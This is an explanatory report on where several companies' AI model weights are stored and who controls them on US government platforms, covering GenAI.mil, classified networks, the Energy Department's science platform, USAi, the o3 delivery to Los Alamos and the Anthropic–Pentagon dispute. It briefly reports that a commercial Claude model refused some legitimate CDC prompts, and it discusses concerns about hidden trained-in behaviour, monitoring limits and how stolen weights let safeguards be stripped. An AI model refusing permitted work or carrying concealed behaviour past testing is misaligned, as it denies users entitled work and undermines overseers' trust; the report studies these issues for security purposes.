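# Custody and security of several companies' AI model weights on shared government computers

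## Model weights and the ways a government can run a company's model

US government agencies now use AI models from several competing companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, often through one shared system. A model's weights are files of numbers, and anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run the model without the company that built it. A company that supplies the government therefore has to ask where its weights will be stored, who will run the machine that holds them, and which rivals' models will run nearby. The answers vary a good deal between government systems.

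### What the weights are

A language model converts text into numbers, performs a very long series of multiplications and additions on them, and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. To train the model, the developer starts with weights that produce gibberish, runs enormous amounts of text through the model in batches, and adjusts each weight slightly after every batch to improve the predictions. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on frontier models (those among the most capable of their time), defines a weight similarly, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.

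Nearly all the expense of a model comes from training it, before the weights file exists. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model takes much less. RAND listed only two requirements beyond the weights. One is computing power, which it priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The other is the architecture, the plan for which calculations happen in which order. Many of a company's engineers need to know the architecture, and RAND judged it harder to keep secret than the weights.

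A user who has a model's weights needs little else to run it, as shown by open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. In July 2026 the chipmaker AMD (2026) published instructions for running Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as soon as it became available. AMD's engineers loaded the weights onto one machine with eight graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), started a local service, and tested it on 1,319 school mathematics problems. They did not use Moonshot's servers to produce the answers.

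### How large the file is

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make a byte. For a model with one trillion weights at 8 bits each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 8 bits = 8,000,000,000,000 bits = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

At 16 bits per weight, the same model takes 2 terabytes. Developers often train at the higher precision and then round the weights to fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but usually slightly less accurate.

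Moonshot's Kimi-K3 has about 2.78 trillion weights, and its files come to 1.56 terabytes. That is roughly 4.5 bits per weight, because Moonshot stored most of the weights at 4 bits and the rest at 16. If all of them were stored at 16 bits, the files would take up about 5.6 terabytes. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to file size unless the precision is also known, and outsiders usually have to estimate both for closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private).

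RAND assumed that frontier models would run to terabytes and keep growing, and that their size would make unauthorised copying easier to notice or stop. This holds for transfers over a monitored network, but size gives less protection against someone with physical access to the machine, since a terabyte or two fits on an ordinary portable drive. Rounding the weights to fewer bits has also offset some of the growth that RAND expected.

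### Why nobody can recall a copy

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft and has nothing to take back. Stolen weights also keep working for whoever holds them, whereas a bank can cancel a stolen card and an administrator can change a stolen password.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence on AI risks, describes why developers cannot fully recall models they have deliberately published. Hosting sites can take the files down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep them or post them elsewhere, and the developer cannot make those users install a correction. The report adds that stolen weights would pose much the same risks, except that a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push companies to deploy their models carefully. Almost the only thing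 that reduces the loss is the arrival of newer models that overtake the stolen one.

Stealing a model's weights also defeats its safeguards. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, many safeguards are in the weights, and whoever obtains the weights could remove those safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted model. Other safeguards, such as request filters and account monitoring, run in separate software on the company's machines, so a stolen copy runs without them. By contrast, a user who tricks a model with a cleverly worded request gets, at most, some bad behaviour for a while and no copy of the model.

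The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted one definite leak of a model that was then near the top of the field, and a second that was debatable. Neither could be undone. RAND cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The two findings are consistent if a leak differs from a theft, but a company about to hand its weights to a customer has reason to worry about both.

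None of this applies to weights that are already public. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model, guarding particular copies of it has no value. Government platforms carry both models with public weights and models with secret weights, so secrecy matters for only some of the models on a shared system.

### Three hosting arrangements

The vendor is the company that developed the model and supplies it to the government. The host is the organisation that operates the machines the model runs on, and it may be the vendor, a cloud company or a government body. Whoever has physical and administrative control of a copy of the weights has custody of it. A vendor can own weights without having custody of them, for example when they are stored in a building its staff are not allowed to enter.

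In the simplest arrangement, the vendor runs the model. An agency employee types a request, the agency's software sends it over an encrypted connection to the vendor's service, and the service returns only the answer. The weights stay on machines that the vendor administers, though the vendor may rent those machines from a cloud company, which then has physical control of them. The vendor can update the model, watch for misuse or close the agency's account. OpenAI sells versions of ChatGPT and of its programming interface this way, and lists both at the Low and Moderate levels of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing and authorising cloud services.

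A commercial cloud authorised for government use adds a third party, the cloud company, between the vendor and the agency. The vendor delivers a copy of the weights to the cloud company, which installs it in a region reserved for government customers and their contractors. The agency sends requests to the cloud company's service, and that company's staff administer the machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) works this way in its GovCloud regions, where US citizens on US soil run the equipment. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* describes a separate deployment account for each vendor on Bedrock, the company's service for running models, and states that vendors cannot get into those accounts. On its public-sector blog, AWS also says that no operator, including its own staff, can reach prompts, answers or weights "during inference", meaning while the model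 is processing a request. This is AWS's description of its own product, and the claim does not cover the weights during delivery or storage.

OpenAI offers ChatGPT Gov as a "self-hosted" experience on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. The label can mislead because the agency hosts only the chat application. The model runs as part of Microsoft's service, so the agency has no custody of the weights.

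Defense Department customers also look at a cloud system's Impact Level (IL), the department's grade for how sensitive the system's data may be. IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 covers data up to Secret. The grade applies to a deployment rather than a model. OpenAI's table lists its programming interface as IL5 when it runs in AWS GovCloud but not when it runs as OpenAI's FedRAMP service. For Secret work, the cloud companies keep separate regions on isolated networks. Precision Federal, a contractor that builds such systems, lists regions from AWS, Microsoft and Google. A commercial company still has custody of a model in one of these isolated regions.

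In the third arrangement, the vendor gives the weights to the agency, and government staff or their contractors load them onto the agency's own hardware. Requests and answers stay inside the agency's network. The agency decides who gets an administrator account and when to install a new version. The best-known case is Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has put an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer. The laboratory has also used ChatGPT Enterprise for scientific research, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov*, so one institution can use more than one arrangement at a time.

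Some government machines have an air gap, meaning they have no network connection to the outside world. According to Precision Federal's *On-prem LLM deployment for air-gapped federal environments* (2026), these machines have no link to the vendor's service, get no automatic updates and send no usage data back out. Staff choose a model, use it for months, and bring in its replacement through a controlled transfer. Who owns a machine doesn't determine whether it has an air gap, because an agency can connect its own server to the internet and a cloud company can disconnect a whole region of its data centers.

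According to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence*, RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment through a programming interface, and deployment on a customer's premises. A vendor that keeps a government customer on its own service adds few new places to protect. Delivering the weights to a government cloud or an agency's machine creates another copy. Any one copy is enough to run the model, so the vendor then depends on the security of a place it does not manage.

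### What the parties stand to lose

Where a model runs affects the security of the vendor's weights, the security of the agency's data, and the continuity of the service. Moving the model closer to the agency tends to protect the data and the service but makes the weights less secure. When the agency uses the vendor's own service, the weights stay with the vendor, but the agency's requests go to a private company that could also switch the service off. On an agency's air-gapped machine, the data stays in place and nobody outside can interrupt the service, but the vendor has to trust the agency with its most valuable file. In a government cloud, both the vendor and the agency have to trust the host.

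Continuity of service became an issue in court in 2026, after the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (AI News, 2026), a reprint of a WIRED story, reports that the government argued Anthropic could disrupt military operations by turning off its model Claude or sending out harmful updates. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a court filing that the company lacks the access to do either and can supply an update only if both the government and the cloud provider approve. AWS makes a commercial argument from the same concern, saying that an agency with several vendors' models already connected can carry on when one becomes unavailable. This is one reason agencies want many models in one place.

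### Four degrees of sharing

A tenant is a party whose software or data shares infrastructure with that of others. Here the tenants are mostly vendors' model deployments, and they can be "in one place" in at least four ways: by sharing a login portal, a cloud, a cluster or a single machine. Each step down that list brings their weights physically closer together and makes their security depend more on isolation, the technical and physical barriers that keep one tenant from reaching another's data or processes.

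A login portal is the loosest way for a government to run a company's model. USAi, a service that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for federal agencies, gives access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and GenAI.mil does much the same for the Defense Department. The user signs in once and picks a model, and the portal forwards the request to wherever that model runs. GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* states that the models operate from FedRAMP-authorised "infrastructure providers", in the plural. Claude, GPT and Gemini could therefore appear in one menu while running in three companies' data centres, sharing no hardware except the portal's own servers. A break-in at such a portal might expose users' accounts and conversations, but it would not by itself give access to the weights, because the portal does not need to hold them.

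GSA's documents also show how easily vendors and cloud hosts can be confused. The privacy policy says that the vendors cannot see prompts, responses or uploaded documents. In its privacy impact assessment of the same service, GSA (2026) lists prompt and response content among the information it shares with "AI Service Providers" so that the models can process it. The two statements conflict if "AI Service Providers" means the vendors. They can both be true if it means the cloud hosts and the vendors have no access to the content, which is how AWS describes Bedrock.

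Sharing one cloud is a closer arrangement. AWS GovCloud offers models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI through one programming interface. The models share a host, its staff and its management software, meaning the programs and administrator accounts that assign machines, start workloads and set permissions across the platform. They may still run in different buildings. AWS's announcement says the models run within the same isolated infrastructure but doesn't specify which, if any, share a cluster or a machine.

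A cluster is a group of machines connected by a fast internal network and managed by one scheduling program. Large models often need one. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a guide from vLLM, an open-source project for running models, the smallest workable set-up for Kimi-K2 on NVIDIA's H800 chips is a cluster of 16 GPUs. Kimi-K2 has one trillion weights at 8 bits each, the 1-terabyte case above. Two vendors' models in one cluster can run on separate machines but still depend on the same network, storage and scheduler. An administrator with full rights over the scheduler may then be able to reach both models.

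If two vendors' models ran on one physical machine, they would share a chassis, its main processor and memory, and perhaps a GPU. The size of frontier models makes this less likely. AMD's set-up for Kimi-K3 spreads the model across all eight GPUs, and the weights plus the working memory for one very long document take up about 71 per cent of each GPU's memory before other overheads. At 8 bits per weight, the model would not have fitted on the machine. A second model of that size would not fit alongside the first, although a small one might. A host can still clear one vendor's model from a machine and load another's the next day.

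## Government platforms that carry several companies' models

The US government publishes very little about the computers that run AI models for its staff, though it publishes a good deal about which companies' models they can use. A company deciding whether to hand over its weights would want to know who runs the platform, which rivals' models it carries, how sensitive the platform's data is, where the weights are stored, and how much equipment the models share. Officials have answered some of these questions for GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's classified networks, an Energy Department science platform, and USAi.

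### GenAI.mil

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 to its roughly three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. The platform initially offered only Google's Gemini for Government. In *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the department credited the launch to a team in its research and engineering office and promised to add other companies' models. That office and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office share responsibility for expanding the platform.

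The other models took most of a year to arrive. The department signed an agreement with xAI, which develops Grok, that same month, as it announced in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. In February 2026, OpenAI announced plans to join the platform. Users got both products on 31 August 2026, as ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. Starshield is SpaceX's brand for government business, and SpaceX now runs Grok. Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over contract terms ended that plan, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

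Preparing a model for the platform caused some of the delay. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), engineers started work on the military version of ChatGPT in February, and in June an OpenAI official still expected to deploy it in early July. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". Staff have to find the computing capacity, track users and their security conditions, and compile the data the model will draw on. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment the model will run in. The National Security Agency (NSA) then looks for ways an attacker could get into that environment and ways the model could get out.

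All three products are accredited at IL5, so staff can use them for sensitive unclassified information but not for Secret information. GenAI.mil is not air-gapped, at least for Gemini, which can check its answers against Google Search.

The number of users has grown quickly. *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the Department of War, reports that the platform passed one million unique users within two months of launch. The department reported 1.6 million in June and 1.7 million at the end of August. On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, also gave a figure of 1.7 million and said that about half a million people seemed to be using generative AI almost every day, according to Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, then reported a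 much higher figure from a senior official. A weekly count of people can't exceed the number who have ever used the platform, so Mazol may have been quoting August's total, from before ChatGPT and Grok drew in new users, or the two officials may have been counting different things.

Even at the lowest of these figures, half a million regular users, the hosts must keep many machines running, and each machine or group of machines that runs a model needs its own copy of the weights.

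Officials have said much less about where those copies are. Gemini for Government comes from Google's cloud division, and Google Cloud (2025) promised the department "timely and seamless integration of new and improved models", which suggests, but does not confirm, that Google hosts and updates the service itself. OpenAI wrote in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that ChatGPT would run in "authorized government cloud infrastructure" but did not name the cloud company. OpenAI's other government products run on both Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, so its past practice doesn't show which company it is using here. The Department of War announced the IL5 accreditation for Grok but did not name a host.

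The public evidence shows only the loosest degree of sharing, a common portal. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article by Lopez for the department's own news service, reports that GenAI.mil originally "hosted a link" to the military version of Gemini. If GenAI.mil still works that way, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok need not share anything beyond that page.

A defense official told Nextgov that engineers built the military ChatGPT in an environment separate from the commercial one, and OpenAI promises that data processed on GenAI.mil stays isolated in the government environment. Both statements are about separating the military from OpenAI's ordinary customers, and they don't specify what, if anything, separates ChatGPT from Grok. AWS GovCloud carries models from both OpenAI and xAI, so the two could be running in the same cloud, or they could share nothing except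 the menu where users choose a model.

### The classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks (*The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*). Oracle joined a few hours after the other seven. The agreements cover IL6, for data up to Secret, and IL7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

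The eight companies that the announcement calls "frontier artificial intelligence companies" sell very different things. OpenAI and SpaceX supply models, GPT and Grok. Reflection, a young company backed by NVIDIA, also develops models. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle matter here mainly as cloud companies that could host other firms' weights. NVIDIA's main business is chips. Google supplies the Gemini models as well as a cloud and purpose-built chips to run them, so it could be both vendor and host.

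The categories overlap, since NVIDIA and Amazon also offer their own models through AWS GovCloud. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, described much the same categories in a television interview quoted by Breaking Defense: open-source suppliers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies "like Microsoft and AWS". Reflection and NVIDIA are the most likely open-source suppliers. Published weights need no guarding, so there are fewer than eight closed models to protect on these networks, and perhaps far fewer.

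An agreement to deploy a model also did not mean that the model was already working. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still settling the details. The department did not disclose dates or payments. Andrew Mapes, then acting deputy to the chief digital and AI officer, spoke of extending GenAI.mil to IL6 and IL7 and expected more models to come online "within the next few months", according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*.

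By September the department had made its clearest progress in replacing Claude on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses in intelligence and operations. Claude had been running on classified networks as part of Maven. On 10 September Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, and that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had now moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both.

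Michael's praise is good evidence that ChatGPT and Grok were both in use on Maven, though weak evidence of their quality, because he was defending the switch. Two competing vendors' closed models therefore serve the same classified product, which is the closest case in the public record to what a cautious vendor would worry about. They may not share hardware, however, because Maven, like a portal, could be sending requests to separate data centres. Vincent also notes that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between the department's workspaces, so an arrangement on Maven may not apply to other classified systems.

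Wider access was still only planned on 22 September, when, according to Harper, Mazol said that the department was "going to" spread frontier models to its Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programmes, which restrict information even more tightly. His statement is consistent with Michael's account of Maven if a few specialised systems already had the new models while most users of the classified networks were waiting for them.

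The vendors have given a few clues about where weights are stored. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI describes its classified deployment as cloud-only, which rules out "edge" equipment such as computers in vehicles or at forward bases. OpenAI also keeps its own safety software running and involves security-cleared staff. These details do not identify the cloud. When OpenAI struck the deal, its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, although OpenAI had just announced a partnership to run them on AWS.

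Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that customers can install in their own buildings, and it includes an appliance that works behind an air gap. Palmer (2025), an executive at Google's public-sector business, announced IL6 authorisation for both in May 2025, on top of earlier accreditations at IL5 and Top Secret. According to Google Cloud, the department can use Gemini models there with Secret data. The authorisation doesn't prove that anyone is doing so. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Michael was still talking with Google about using its AI agents on classified systems, and that he said of those networks, "then we'll get to classified and top secret".

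The hardware in those discussions affects whether rival models could share a machine. Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* describes negotiations, first reported by The Information, over adding racks of GPUs to Google Distributed Cloud and installing Google's own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), in accredited classified environments for the first time. A host could easily reassign a GPU rack to another vendor's model, but casual reuse of TPUs is less likely because they suit models that engineers have adapted to them.

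The list of eight does not include every company whose models are on secret systems. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the administration's attempt to ban the company.

### The Energy Department's science platform

The Energy Department is building the American Science and Security Platform, the centre of a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. An executive order of 24 November 2025 launched the programme, called the Genesis Mission. *The Genesis Mission Platform*, a department document, describes a single system that joins supercomputers, experimental facilities and data. An infrastructure team drawn from all 17 national laboratories is responsible for building it, together with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons.

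In the Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, the team promises to host "frontier-scale" models for use across the laboratories, in open, restricted and classified environments. It also promises to serve trillions of tokens a minute. Even one trillion a minute, or about 17 billion a second, would take a very large number of machines and many copies of the weights.

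The fact sheet describes a platform that would combine cloud services with the department's own high-performance computers, so a vendor's weights could be held by a cloud company, a laboratory, or both. Los Alamos, one of the 17 laboratories, already runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer.

The plan also suggests that vendors' models would share infrastructure more closely than they do on GenAI.mil. The team wants to assign computing resources to each AI agent "at the platform level" while keeping hundreds of agents running. That requires one piece of management software to track a common pool of machines and assign jobs to them. Several vendors' models in such a pool would share at least a scheduler, and possibly a cluster. The pool might also hold the government's own models, because the team intends to train models with up to a trillion weights. The fact sheet lists security for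 models and data at different classification levels among the things the team will deliver. It gives no method, and it leaves open whether the team would keep one vendor's weights apart from another's at the same level.

The fact sheet names no vendors. Press coverage of the Genesis Mission tends to take company names from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), which lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It also lists cloud companies such as AWS and CoreWeave, chipmakers such as AMD and Cerebras, the consulting firm Accenture, and XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions. All 24 signed memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to cooperate and normally commit neither side to buying or supplying anything. Some signatories had active projects with the department or its laboratories, and others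 had only replied to a request for information. Signing a memorandum is not evidence that a company has delivered a model, let alone its weights.

The classified part of the plan was at an even earlier stage that month. The National Nuclear Security Administration had asked model developers, cloud companies and universities for ideas on developing and deploying AI in classified settings, with replies due by 23 January 2026 (*NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission*, 2025). In its April fact sheet, the department promised to host frontier models on classified systems. It has not published a list of the closed models running on the platform.

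### USAi

GSA has said that USAi, its portal for federal agencies, offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. USAi uses several infrastructure providers, which weakly suggests that at least some of the models run in different places. Impact Levels are a Defense Department grade, so they don't describe what a civilian agency may put into USAi.

The models on USAi may have changed since GSA described them. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology by the end of September, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The order covers both GSA and the agencies that use USAi, so Claude may no longer be available there. In late August a judge ruled that the Defense Department had acted unlawfully in labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label was separate from the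 president's order, so the ruling doesn't by itself show whether USAi users can still choose Claude.

A portal makes it fairly easy to remove a model. If a cloud company or the vendor holds the weights, GSA can take the model off the menu without handling them. Removal is harder for an agency that has loaded the model onto its own machines, because someone must also account for each copy.

### Why the government wants several vendors

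The Defense Department says it uses several companies' models to avoid "vendor lock", the position of a customer who can't leave a supplier without great cost or disruption. The phrase, or something close to it, appears in both the May announcement of the classified agreements and the August announcement of Grok. Michael was blunter in September, when he told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of its quarrel with Anthropic. His remark makes sense only for classified work, because Gemini had been on the unclassified GenAI.mil since December.

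The department's policy of buying models from several companies was a sensible one that predated the dispute, but the dispute made it urgent. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI and the company behind Grok, and had also signed Google and Anthropic. When GenAI.mil launched with only Gemini, officials were already calling it the first of several models.

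Claude had also become hard to replace. Michael's figure of 90 per cent came more than six months after the president's order, even though the department wanted Claude gone. Federal News Network reported that military users had been slow to give it up, and that many people across the government considered Anthropic's tools better than its competitors'. An agency with a second model already installed and tested would have started from a better position. The military ChatGPT took so long to prepare that an agency could hardly have waited for a supplier to drop out before looking for another.

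Michael also argues that access to several companies' models improves quality, because the leading model changes from month to month and an agency tied to one company has to accept whatever that company has. Staff also find that different models suit different jobs. The official who spoke to Nextgov preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text, and Lopez suggests that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". However, the companies train their models on much of the same public text, so three models that agree may have picked up the same error.

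If models from different companies, such as ChatGPT and Grok, run in one cloud, a failure or break-in there could affect them all. Michael seems to have had this risk in mind when describing the May agreements as a way to get "diversity of supply", since they cover infrastructure companies as well as model developers. The benefit depends on how the department spreads the models across the infrastructure companies, which it hasn't disclosed.

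A shortage of computing power may instead encourage the Pentagon to share machines among models. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said at the September conference that capacity would be hard to come by for both industry and the Pentagon. Stanley proposed matching the size of the model to the job. Another obvious option is to keep scarce machines busy by letting several models draw on one pool, which is roughly what the Energy Department has in mind. This would save money but bring rival companies' weights closer together. Nobody at the Pentagon has publicly said that it does this.

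### What is documented and what is undisclosed

In all four cases, officials have not said whether competitors' models run on the same machines, which is the question that matters most to a vendor with valuable weights.

| Platform | Documented | Closest sharing documented | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | The Defense Department runs it. Gemini has been available since December 2025, and ChatGPT and Grok since 31 August 2026. All three hold IL5. | A portal | Who hosts ChatGPT and Grok; whether any of the three models share a cloud, a cluster or a machine |
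| Defense Department classified networks | Eight companies have agreements covering IL6 and IL7. ChatGPT and Grok are in use on Maven. OpenAI allows cloud deployment only. | One software product, Maven | Which clouds hold the weights; which of the eight companies' products are live; whether ChatGPT and Grok share machines |
| American Science and Security Platform | The Energy Department plans to host frontier-scale models in open, restricted and classified environments. It has memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. | None yet, though the plan describes pooled computing | Which vendors' closed models it runs; who has custody of the weights; whether rival models share machines |
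| USAi | GSA runs it for federal agencies. The models run on FedRAMP-authorised infrastructure from more than one provider. | A portal | Which provider hosts which model; whether Claude is still available; whether any models share machines |

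## Who controls the weights after delivery

Once a vendor has delivered a model's weights, other people decide how to install them, who may use them, and when to replace or delete them. The vendor may keep some influence through its contract, the software it runs around the model, or what it puts into the next version. The best public evidence concerns OpenAI, which sent weights to a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Anthropic, which had to describe its military deployments in court after a dispute with the Defense Department.

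### The delivery to Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or another model in that series. Researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model.

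Venado was less than two years old. It has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU. Scientists spent its first year on problems such as new materials, disease treatment and the resilience of the electricity grid. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) explained that the plan was always to move Venado to a secure network later, and it moved to a classified network in 2025. Its work now includes the ageing of plutonium and defences against biological threats.

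*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), an article on the news site Vox, describes how the weights reached the laboratory. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model, according to a Vox passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. On 28 August the laboratory announced that o3 was running on Venado.

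Carrying the files by hand kept them off any network between OpenAI and the laboratory. It also made the change of custody unusually clear, because a person brought the weights through the gate. The laboratory didn't say in its announcement whether OpenAI had encrypted the files, whether OpenAI's representative took the drives back, or how many copies staff made during installation.

OpenAI still owns o3, but the laboratory has custody of this copy. The government owns Los Alamos, and a private contractor, Triad National Security, manages it for the National Nuclear Security Administration. Contractor employees therefore probably administer the machine, although the announcement doesn't say who can open the model files. Researchers at the three laboratories only need to send prompts and read answers.

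The barriers that keep state secrets inside the classified network should also help to protect the weights. The weights are presumably a trade secret rather than a state secret, since OpenAI also sold access to o3 to the public. However, a laboratory that is very good at protecting weapons data may not have thought much about protecting a company's weights from its competitors, who could also be suppliers to the laboratory.

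The 2025 announcement names no other vendor's model on Venado, but it mentions more AI computing to come, including a new machine planned for 2026 and further work with NVIDIA and OpenAI. The Energy Department's later plan for a shared science platform would make several companies' models available to the laboratories, so Los Alamos may not stay with a single vendor. Demand for o3 was overwhelming from the start, according to the passage that van der Weij quotes, and scientists who depend on a model will be reluctant to give it back.

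### Installation and testing

Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The judge in Anthropic's court case found it undisputed that Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it supplies the model to the department or one of its main contractors (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

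The cloud company and the department then test the model before anyone approves it for operational use. Testers give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's work. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

Most of these details come from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the Anthropic executive who also denied that the company could sabotage Claude during a war. He was not a neutral witness, but his account is better evidence than a company's word alone because the government didn't rebut what he said about Anthropic's access, and its own lawyers relied on his description of the testing.

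Testing can show that a model refuses legitimate requests or makes too many mistakes. It is much less useful for finding behaviour that appears only in situations nobody thought to try, so the department can reasonably worry about what a vendor has trained into a model even after the model passes. The judge noted that the department's record did not discuss its own testing or explain why testing would miss the problems the department feared.

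After installation, Anthropic knows very little about what its model is doing. On the commercial service, the company's software can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which scores prompts for risk. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The company's usage policy still applies, but a host could break it without Anthropic finding out.

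### Who can change a running model

On 2 March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo explaining why the department considered the company a risk. He argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" over the military, and that it could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He attributed the veto to restrictions in the contract, but disabling Claude would require technical access, which Anthropic denied having.

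Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington on 22 April, states that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" once a host has installed Claude in a secure government system. Anthropic's staff can't log in to change the model or turn it off, and the company can't push out an update on its own. The weights stay as they were when installed. To change how Claude behaves there, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud company and the department then test and install in place of the old one.

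Michael also wrote that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. This is a fair worry about a service that the vendor keeps changing, but not about fixed weights on someone else's machine. Anthropic can introduce new data there only by delivering a new model.

In later sworn statements, Michael explained his claim that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He said the company's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the officials would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude. Press reports in the court record connect that episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

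Anthropic replied that it had never asked to approve operations and had offered contract wording to rule out a veto. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the department that the company had no objection to how Claude was used in that operation. Even by Michael's account, neither episode involved Anthropic interfering with a running model. An official might well refuse to work with a company that expects a telephone call before the military makes an exception, but the call is a contractual requirement, and the military would be physically able to ignore it.

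According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government had backed away from the claim of back-door access by August. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings outsiders can't fully inspect. Its remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and political judgments into a model before delivering it.

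That concern has some substance, because the vendor decides what goes into each new version. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could influence the department's use of a model before deployment but not after. This influence can cause problems even without malice. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Claude's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. But every vendor has this influence over its own models, and the department can test a new version or decline to install it.

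### The dispute in the courts

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department was negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop the bans. He said he would otherwise label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them.

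Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using its technology, and in early March Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws. Challenges under one of those laws go directly to the appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

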